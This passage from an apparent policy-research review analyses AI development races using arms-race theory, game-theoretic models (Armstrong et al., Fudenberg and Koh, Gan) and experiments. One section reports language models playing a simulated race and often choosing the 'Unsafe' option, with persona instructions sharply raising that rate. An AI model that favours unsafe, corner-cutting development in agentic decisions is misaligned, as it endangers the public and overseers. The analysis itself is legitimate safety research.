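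The studies also disagree about causation. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. The link would be spurious if, for example, countries armed because they already expected a war. Researchers now broadly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but disagree about whether the races cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does.

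### Whether there is an AI arms race

Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that there was no AI arms race under Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Growth of 4 or 5 percent a year is normal, and a race requires more than 10 percent. One outside estimate put US military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget.

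The figures have risen since. For 2026 the Trump administration requested $13.4 billion for autonomous military systems, roughly 1.4 percent of the Pentagon's request, although this category includes many drones and is not directly comparable with the 2020 estimate. The administration also sought a 13 percent rise in total defence spending. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 percent in 2025, though outside estimates of its actual spending are higher. Wallace's definition requires both countries to pass its threshold, and on these numbers only the United States would.

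Private spending is growing much faster. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon expected to increase their combined capital spending by 77 percent in a year, from about $410 billion to $725 billion. Most of that money pays for data centres that serve ordinary customers, so the increase is good evidence of a commercial race but weak evidence of a military one.

Scharre still thought that military competition in AI was dangerous. If machines make decisions faster than people can, each military may feel forced to remove people from decisions to kill in order to keep up. Competition could also lead militaries to field systems before testing them properly. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. But investigators blamed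 pressure to meet a schedule, and the programme's manager mentioned a funding deadline. Organisations evidently cut tests even without a foreign rival, so skipped tests alone do not prove that a race caused them to be skipped.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be harmful even if no race existed. Governments that believe in one may distrust each other, neglect safety and start the race they feared. The missile gap supports their argument, since American programmes grew in response to Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. Official language is also a concern. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) recounts that the US government called its July 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race". In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon then judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Scharre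 had warned about a similar trade-off, but the strategy's wording does not show which tests, if any, anyone skipped.

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke went further in The Wire China, arguing that China did not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its main policy was to spread existing AI through the economy. They wrote that the race was between American companies, which used China as a justification. Their account fits the Chinese government better than Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented superintelligence as the company's goal, and Alibaba had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years.

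In Richardson's terms, the dispute is about how strongly China reacts to American AI. If it reacts strongly, US restraint would slow China too. If China is building AI mainly for its own economic reasons, US restraint would do little to slow it, but Chinese progress alone would also not be enough evidence that American companies must hurry because of China.

### What differs between missiles and AI

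Inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they could count missiles, because a model is a file that its owner can copy, and its strength depends on the task. The think tank CEPA warns that, with so many statistics available, "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". A treaty could limit large data centres, which satellites can find, but satellite images don't show what the chips inside are computing. Rivals under such a limit could still compete through better algorithms, much as the nuclear rivals could still add warheads under the freeze on launchers. Closer inspection might reveal the algorithms, which would help the inspectors' country catch up.

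AI's civilian uses make Jervis's second condition worse. The same model can find software flaws for an owner to repair or an attacker to exploit, and an outsider may be unable to tell which is intended until someone acts. It is less clear whether AI favours attack overall, since defenders can use it too. Civilian uses also change the role of cost in Richardson's equations. A missile is a continuing expense, which eventually discourages a country from buying more, whereas a profitable AI system helps to pay for the next one. If AI earns more than it costs, this restraint disappears and investment grows even if nobody reacts to a rival. Competition between states would then not explain all of the growth.

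Private ownership makes an agreement harder in one way and easier in another. The superpowers owned their missiles and could agree to destroy them, whereas a US–China treaty on AI would have to control companies that are also racing each other at home. But a government can impose a rule on all the companies in its territory and punish violators, which no authority could do to the United States and the Soviet Union. Scharre gives the example of stock markets, where regulators automatically halt trading when prices move too fast.

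The risk of losing control of AI has only a weak parallel in the Cold War. Nuclear weapons could go off by accident, but they could not copy themselves or resist being switched off. A nuclear power could also expect to avoid destruction as long as deterrence held. But if Tegmark is right that whoever builds an uncontrollable AI loses too, each state has a reason for restraint whatever its rival does, provided its leaders believe in the danger. Nuclear tests left little doubt about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, whereas governments and AI developers still disagree about how likely a loss of control is. A government that considers it very unlikely may want to race against one that considers it likely, even if both otherwise understand the technology equally well.

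## The 2013 race model and experiments with race games

Richardson's equations describe how many weapons rivals build, but not how carefully they build them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully competing developers build AI. Several teams race to build the first very powerful system, and each can go faster by skipping safety precautions. A journal published the model in 2016, and later researchers have changed its assumptions one at a time to see which results still hold.

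### Capability, safety and enmity

Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and scores 0.1. A weaker team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.4 and scores 0.2. The weaker team wins, and its AI has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster.

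A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. That rarely changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1. In every version of the model, a higher μ means less risk.

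### How much safety a known lead buys

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up has two options. It can accept defeat and receive *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking does not pay if

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*.

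The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake with a level just under 0.2. The runner-up would accept that nearly 20 percent chance of success because, at an enmity of 1, it gains nothing from the leader's success. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and at an enmity of 0.3 or below, the leader can be completely safe.

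The formula supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a comfortable lead lets a country be careful. But halving enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead does, and a policy that widens the lead may also increase enmity. If the lead grows by half while enmity doubles, the leader is less safe than before.

### When teams know less

At the other extreme, no team knows even its own capability. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the remaining problems are. All *n* teams then face the same choice, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Turning a defeat into a win is worth *s* × *e*, since the team receives *s* instead of *s*(1 − *e*). But the cut also makes the team's AI riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs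 ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability *x*. Its safety is *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The weakest teams take the biggest risks, but they win only if their rivals are also weak.

The formulas give these chances of disaster:

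| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because five teams are rarely all weak.

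The authors were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest and that, at high enmity, public knowledge is generally the most dangerous, because two teams that know they are close both cut corners. This would be awkward for arms control, which relied on satellites to show each superpower what the other had. The last row of the table shows a partial exception, since public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

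### What the model assumes

In the model, each team chooses its level of safety only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same result step by step, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. Real companies can also increase safety, for instance when a test reveals something alarming shortly before release. With only one choice, the model's teams cannot do this or punish a rival that cuts corners.

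The model also assumes that safety work only slows a team down. This assumption fits a two-month delay for outside testing quite well, but it fits less well when safety research makes a system follow its users' instructions more reliably, since customers will pay for that. When safety work also makes a system more useful, the model overstates the pressure to cut precautions.

In the 2013 model, the race has one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In practice, several companies release powerful AI models within months of each other, and a careless company in third place could also cause a disaster.

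Finally, in the model, teams gain by finishing first. This assumption fits a technology that gives lasting dominance to whoever has it better than it fits the market for AI subscriptions, where several companies can have paying customers at once. The enmity parameter, *e*, partly accounts for this. If second place is nearly as good as first, *e* is close to 0 and the teams have little reason to cut corners.

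The payoffs also exclude the harm a disaster would do to the public. In the example with a 70 percent chance of disaster, the leader weighs only its own loss.

### If the strongest team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the rule that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the chance that the first one wins is

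e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *k* is each state's capability minus its safety and e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If one state is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 62 percent when *m* is 5, and 99 percent when *m* is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

Adding luck to the model changes its result about information. Public knowledge still makes close rivals more reckless, but states that discover they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is stronger except in highly decisive races, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. As an example, they quote Albert Einstein, who said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

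Whether publishing the gap between American and Chinese models makes the race safer therefore depends partly on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. AI seems to involve some of both, since adding chips to a known method gives fairly predictable gains, but the timing of new algorithms is hard to predict.

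They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. Safety is then a public good, like clean air, and each state has an incentive to leave the effort to the other.

In other models, a wide gap does not always lower the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Under the 2013 formula, however, a larger lead never makes the leader less safe.

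### Splitting an industry among more companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does. When the same total budget is split among more companies, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

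In the model, reaching AGI is worth the risk to the company that does so if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

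An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 10, and a 50 percent chance of earning the winner 6. A company alone in the field would expect 3 − 5 = −2, so it would not build AGI. But if a rival is certain to build it, a company that stays out expects −5, while one that joins with an even chance of winning expects −3.5. Joining is better for the company as long as it does not make a catastrophe more likely, but in the paper's model it would.

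A company in this position might sincerely want regulation and keep racing until it comes. According to UChicago Harris, the authors conclude this about AI leaders who warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. A call for common rules could therefore be both self-interested and good policy. The authors also find that one company can sometimes slow its rivals by credibly committing to caution. This contradicts the second premise of the erosion argument, that less careful rivals will take the ground a cautious company gives up.

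In the model, limiting each company's chips or money always delays AGI but does not always make it safer. Below the critical number of companies, a larger budget increases both safety and speed, so a limit can increase the risk. According to the paper, there is some merit in combining fewer companies with more support for each, and in a public project that puts safety first. The model does not account for harm from the resulting concentration of power.

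Models differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones reduce recklessness. So it would be unwise to justify a merger of AI companies by claiming that fewer competitors are generally safer.

### A race over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single choice with a series of rounds, in each of which a developer plays Safe or Unsafe. Unsafe is faster, but it risks a disaster that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Developers change strategy over time by copying others who earn more, so they do not need to calculate an equilibrium.

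*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives a compact version of the payoffs. Suppose a safe developer needs 10 rounds to win a prize of 100, an unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast, and the smaller sums earned along the way are negligible. Two safe developers share the prize after 10 rounds, so each earns 5 per round. Two unsafe developers share it after 6.7 rounds, so each earns 7.5 per round if they avoid disaster. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, or 15 per round, and the safe one gets nothing.

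Let *p* be the chance of disaster. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if 5 is greater than 7.5 × (1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above 33 percent. But a *p* just above 33 percent is not enough to make safety spread. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, a safe developer averages 2.5 per round and an unsafe one averages 11.25 × (1 − *p*), so the safe developer earns more only if *p* is above 78 percent.

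When the risk of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, developers choose Unsafe although they would all be better off safe, so regulation helps them. Above 78 percent, they choose Safe without regulation. Below 33 percent, a rule that forces them to be safe makes them lose more from slower development than they gain from avoiding disasters. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating every kind of AI race in the same way could therefore do harm. In slow races, they also find conditions in which society would gain if developers took more risks than they choose to.

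"Society" here means only the developers. If each disaster in the example also reduced outsiders' payoffs by 50 per round, safety would be better overall once *p* passed about 4 percent instead of 33 percent. Regulation would help over a much wider range of *p*, and the developers would have no more reason to be safe.

### Testing the race on people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran a version of this game as an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through an online service for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant.

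Choosing Safe moved a player forward 1 step, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more than Safe in every round, whatever the other player did.

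A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in four rounds out of ten had a 24 percent chance of losing everything.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, 55.8 percent in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent in the 90 percent group. Before collecting data, Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players' attitudes to risk would matter. They found neither effect. They added the 10 percent group later, and about 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60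 percent group. When they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the risk level no longer had a statistically significant effect.

They then looked for other patterns and found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had chosen it. This was the most robust result in their main analysis, but it was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in another analysis that allowed for differences between pairs.

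The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is mixed. After both players had chosen Safe in a round, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again.

The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points per round at no risk. By contrast, falling behind in AI would not protect a company from a catastrophe.

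### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) compared 60 records of play from each of seven language models in the two-player game with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

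For five of the models, the researchers broke the rates down by maximum risk. They also used a model by Domingos and Han to calculate what a theoretical population would do if its members copied successful strategies.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theoretical population** | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| **People** | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
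| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

Neither people nor any of these five models made the sudden switch to safety that the theory predicts between 60 and 90 percent. Domingos and Han could get the theory close to human behaviour only by assuming a lot of random variation and players who barely favoured the better-paid strategies. Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

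People also varied much more than the models. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Claude Opus 5 used only two, both beginning with each player choosing Safe. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but more than half its games fitted none of the eleven patterns. Matching the human average is therefore weak evidence that a model can stand in for people in this kind of research.

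Telling a model to play a very risk-seeking company executive, instead of a very cautious one, raised its share of Unsafe choices by between 50.5 and 98.3 percentage points. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played. If companies let AI agents make development decisions, the wording of an agent's instructions might matter more than the risks it faces.

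The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2, 26.8 and 21.9 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of competition itself.

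It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its choices could also depend on which letter stood for Safe.

### From players to companies

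The games are most useful for checking the third premise of the erosion argument, that competitors expect their rivals to be less careful and act on that expectation. Unsafe play spread in the experiment without anyone needing to be malicious or fond of risk. Many players seem to have responded to the other player's last move.

The clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals relax theirs resemble a strategy that Domingos and Han call Conditionally Safe. A player using it starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last choice. Two such players stay safe for the whole race as long as each sees the other's moves correctly. If one wrongly believes the other chose Unsafe, it chooses Unsafe in response, the other copies it, and the two take turns being unsafe until another mistake breaks the cycle.

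Participants in the experiment saw every move on a screen, so they could not easily misread what a rival had done. AI companies learn about each other's precautions mostly from published reports, leaks and former employees. Their managers could misjudge a rival, as American analysts misjudged Soviet missiles, and relax a safeguard in response to a company that had kept its own. To avoid this, a company can require strong evidence before it retaliates, or retaliate less than fully, but a rival that really is careless gains time either way.

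The experiment is a poor guide to how much risk a company would take. The players were strangers competing for £2, with no employees, customers or regulators to answer to. They also risked only their own earnings, whereas a real AI race also endangers other people. If someone else had borne the loss, players might have taken more risk, or less if that person had been in the room with them.

The players also could not make promises, because the game gave them no way to communicate. Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring and liability to future versions. Until someone does, these experiments can show how people behave in a race without commitments, but not how much competition it takes to make them break a commitment.

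## Models in which companies can choose to slow down

Real companies can watch each other and speed up or slow down as they go, unlike the teams in the 2013 model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published in September 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh examine when two such companies would slow down together purely to protect their profits, without a government forcing them.

### Two companies and a safety threshold

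In the model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (as fast as possible) and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the total progress it has made so far. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed *g*. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as much in a year as the capability of a company at full speed.

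There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard rises or stays the same as the leader gets further above it. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Even if development pauses above the threshold, the existing AI remains dangerous until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, each company earns

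profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

A company at full speed raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both profits grow at rate α − β when both companies are at full speed.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a company always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two companies that are level race up to the threshold and then stay at it as it rises at speed *g*. If they are already somewhat above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are very far above it, they keep racing. When one company is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader stops and waits at the most profitable point.

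### When pacing pays

Suppose two companies start level at the threshold, each with a yearly profit of 1, and discount future profits at the rate *r*. The value of each strategy to each company, if both follow it forever, is

pacing: 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β))

racing: 1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is worth under the actual, changing hazard. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

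λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by moving at speed *g* instead of 1. With invented values of *g* = 0.5, α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, it is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The companies therefore gain from joint pacing once the hazard from racing reaches 2 percent a year.

At that point pacing becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one too. If a company is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α by slowing to speed *g*. That is 5 percent a year in the example, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5 percent. In a joint slowdown the leader would give up only 2 percent, because its rival's slower progress would restore the other 3.

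| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategy is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β)** | Under 2% a year | Only racing |
| **Between the two cutoffs** | 2% to 5% a year | Racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α** | Over 5% a year | Only pacing |

The lowest region is a Deadlock, where an agreement to slow down would make both companies worse off, and the middle region is a stag hunt. Some companies talk as if they were in a stag hunt. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei said he would prefer that too but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Such statements are weak evidence, because a company that intended to race might say the same thing.

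Companies can also start to prefer pacing only at a much higher risk of disaster than the public does. Suppose a year of joint racing raised profits by about half, so that α − β is 0.4. With *g* at 0.5, the lower cutoff would be 0.2, and the companies would prefer racing until the chance of disaster reached about 18 percent a year. This figure is only a rough indication, because the model would then hold only if companies discounted future profits by more than 40 percent a year, which is extreme. But it shows how fast-growing profits can make a very dangerous race attractive to companies.

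Faster safety progress favours pacing because it reduces the extra growth that racing offers. Restraint is also easier to start before companies have gone far past what they can make safe. In the example, with a hazard of 3 percent and a discount rate of 8 percent, two evenly matched companies would wait for safety if it could catch up within about 3.4 years. If it needed longer, they would earn more by continuing to race.

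A deal between companies that benefits them both could still put the public at risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that, for some values in the middle region, both companies could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

### Hidden progress

Companies often use a new AI model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A company that breaks a joint pace can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but it cannot close the gap.

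In the middle region, pacing lasts only if the lag before companies see each other's progress is short enough. With the example's numbers and a discount rate of 8 percent, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about seven months at a hazard of 2.1 percent, 2.9 years at 2.5 percent and 6.3 years at 3 percent. The lag therefore needs to be short when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that one way to shorten it is to have outside evaluators, such as those from the testing organisation METR, work inside the companies.

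This differs from the 2013 model, in which ignorance is always safest, because a company that can respond during the race can deter its rival, provided it can see what the rival is doing.

Being able to see a rival stop does not always end a race, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can stop for good but cannot restart. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. The same happens however quickly they detect a stop if each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. With moderate trust, faster detection can even do harm at first, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Even an inspection system with accurate reports could therefore fail unless the companies also believed that their rivals wanted to stop.

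### How much a common rule could slow the race

Fudenberg and Koh show when restraint is possible, but not how much difference it would make. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate that difference for three competing companies. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

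Each company divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Total compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do. As AI improves, the same research compute becomes up to ten times as productive. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the hazard at every later stage. If a company uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research for a year, the hazard from then on is about 64 percent lower than it would otherwise be.

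Some of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, and it accumulates month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down gives a company more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but also more months of exposure at that level. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the added knowledge is larger than the harm from the added exposure. If safety research taught the companies nothing, delay would only add danger, and companies would not slow down either when racing or under a common rule.

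The companies have two reasons to finish early. They discount later payoffs by 0.25 percent a month, and a head start improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. For a company level with its rivals, a one-month lead raises its expected payoff by about 2.5 percent. With discounting included, finishing a month earlier is worth about 2.75 percent.

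Going faster also makes a catastrophe more likely, but two thirds of the resulting loss falls on the other two companies. Each company therefore keeps speeding up until saving one more month would add 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points, to the total hazard. Gan divides this figure into three parts:

- discounting, 0.25 points;
- the externality, 0.5 points, which comes from ignoring the rivals' losses;
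- the contest for the prize, 7.5 points.

A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would take account of all their losses. The prize would not affect the rule, because one of the companies wins it at any speed. Under that rule, the companies would stop speeding up at 0.25 points.

| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
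| **Three companies racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No prize for speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, delay of at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Two companies racing** | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **Four or five companies racing** | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule comes close to banning capability research, at least at first. But after compute has doubled every six months for 69 months, 0.06 percent of a company's compute is more than three times what it would have used for research at the start of a race. The 69-month figure therefore depends heavily on compute continuing to double at that rate throughout a slowdown. A government that tolerated a delay of only a year would remove less than half of the danger.

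### Safety audits without speed limits

Gan tests the effect of requiring more safety research without limiting the companies' speed. When every company's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing companies raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed lowers that chance to 4.1 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, under which six companies agreed to safety audits but no limit on speed, could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

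In that calculation, however, the racing companies spend 75 percent of their compute on capability research and 25 percent on safety, which leaves nothing for customers. They can do this because the model does not count revenue earned along the way. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips, so Gan probably overstates how much they would offset a safety requirement by racing harder. Gan also does not model how well audits work. An auditor who could block a training run would limit speed in practice.

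Restraint by one company also achieves much less than a common rule. If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A common rule reduces that chance about four times as much. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company's power to slow its rivals. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business and by speeding up if it is small.

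Gan's most surprising result is that if every company published all its capability findings immediately, the companies would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. No company could get ahead by doing more research. Each company's research would also make the shared technology more dangerous, so each would take the full hazard into account. But if companies could delay publication or keep some work private, they would again gain from speed. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings. It treats the danger as loss of control, so it does not count the harm criminals could do with published research.

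### Which results survive a change of inputs

The 18 months and the 75 percent in the table are inputs, not findings. Gan took them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that gives these numbers "for the sake of example". The number of companies and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe under strict regulation come from the same document. Gan used the 40 percent figure to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger.

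If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to 3.8 percent. If a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent. The finding that the rule lowers the risk is therefore fairly robust, as long as safety research continues to be effective. However, the rule's potential benefit is much smaller in the 25 percent case, at 21 percentage points instead of 69.

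The importance of the prize is less certain. Removing it first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it when the companies already count each other's losses closes only 39 percent, because the prize and the externality multiply each other's effects. The average of the two orders is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent in the 25 percent case, where the externality becomes the larger cause.

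Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether the real contest is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is below about 12 percent, discounting and the externality alone are enough to make companies spend more than half their compute on it.

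A common rule would also need policing, because a company that sped up in secret would still improve its odds of winning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on states, finds that policing gets harder during a long pause, because growing compute lets a cheater catch up sooner with the frontier where the pause stopped it.

### When competition makes products safer

Companies compete on more than speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency is fined or loses reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to prevent such mistakes.

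An agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly mistakes can expand and take customers from its rivals. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. With *m* firms, and with γ measuring how similar their products are on a scale from 0 to 1, a firm's incentive to reduce its costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ).

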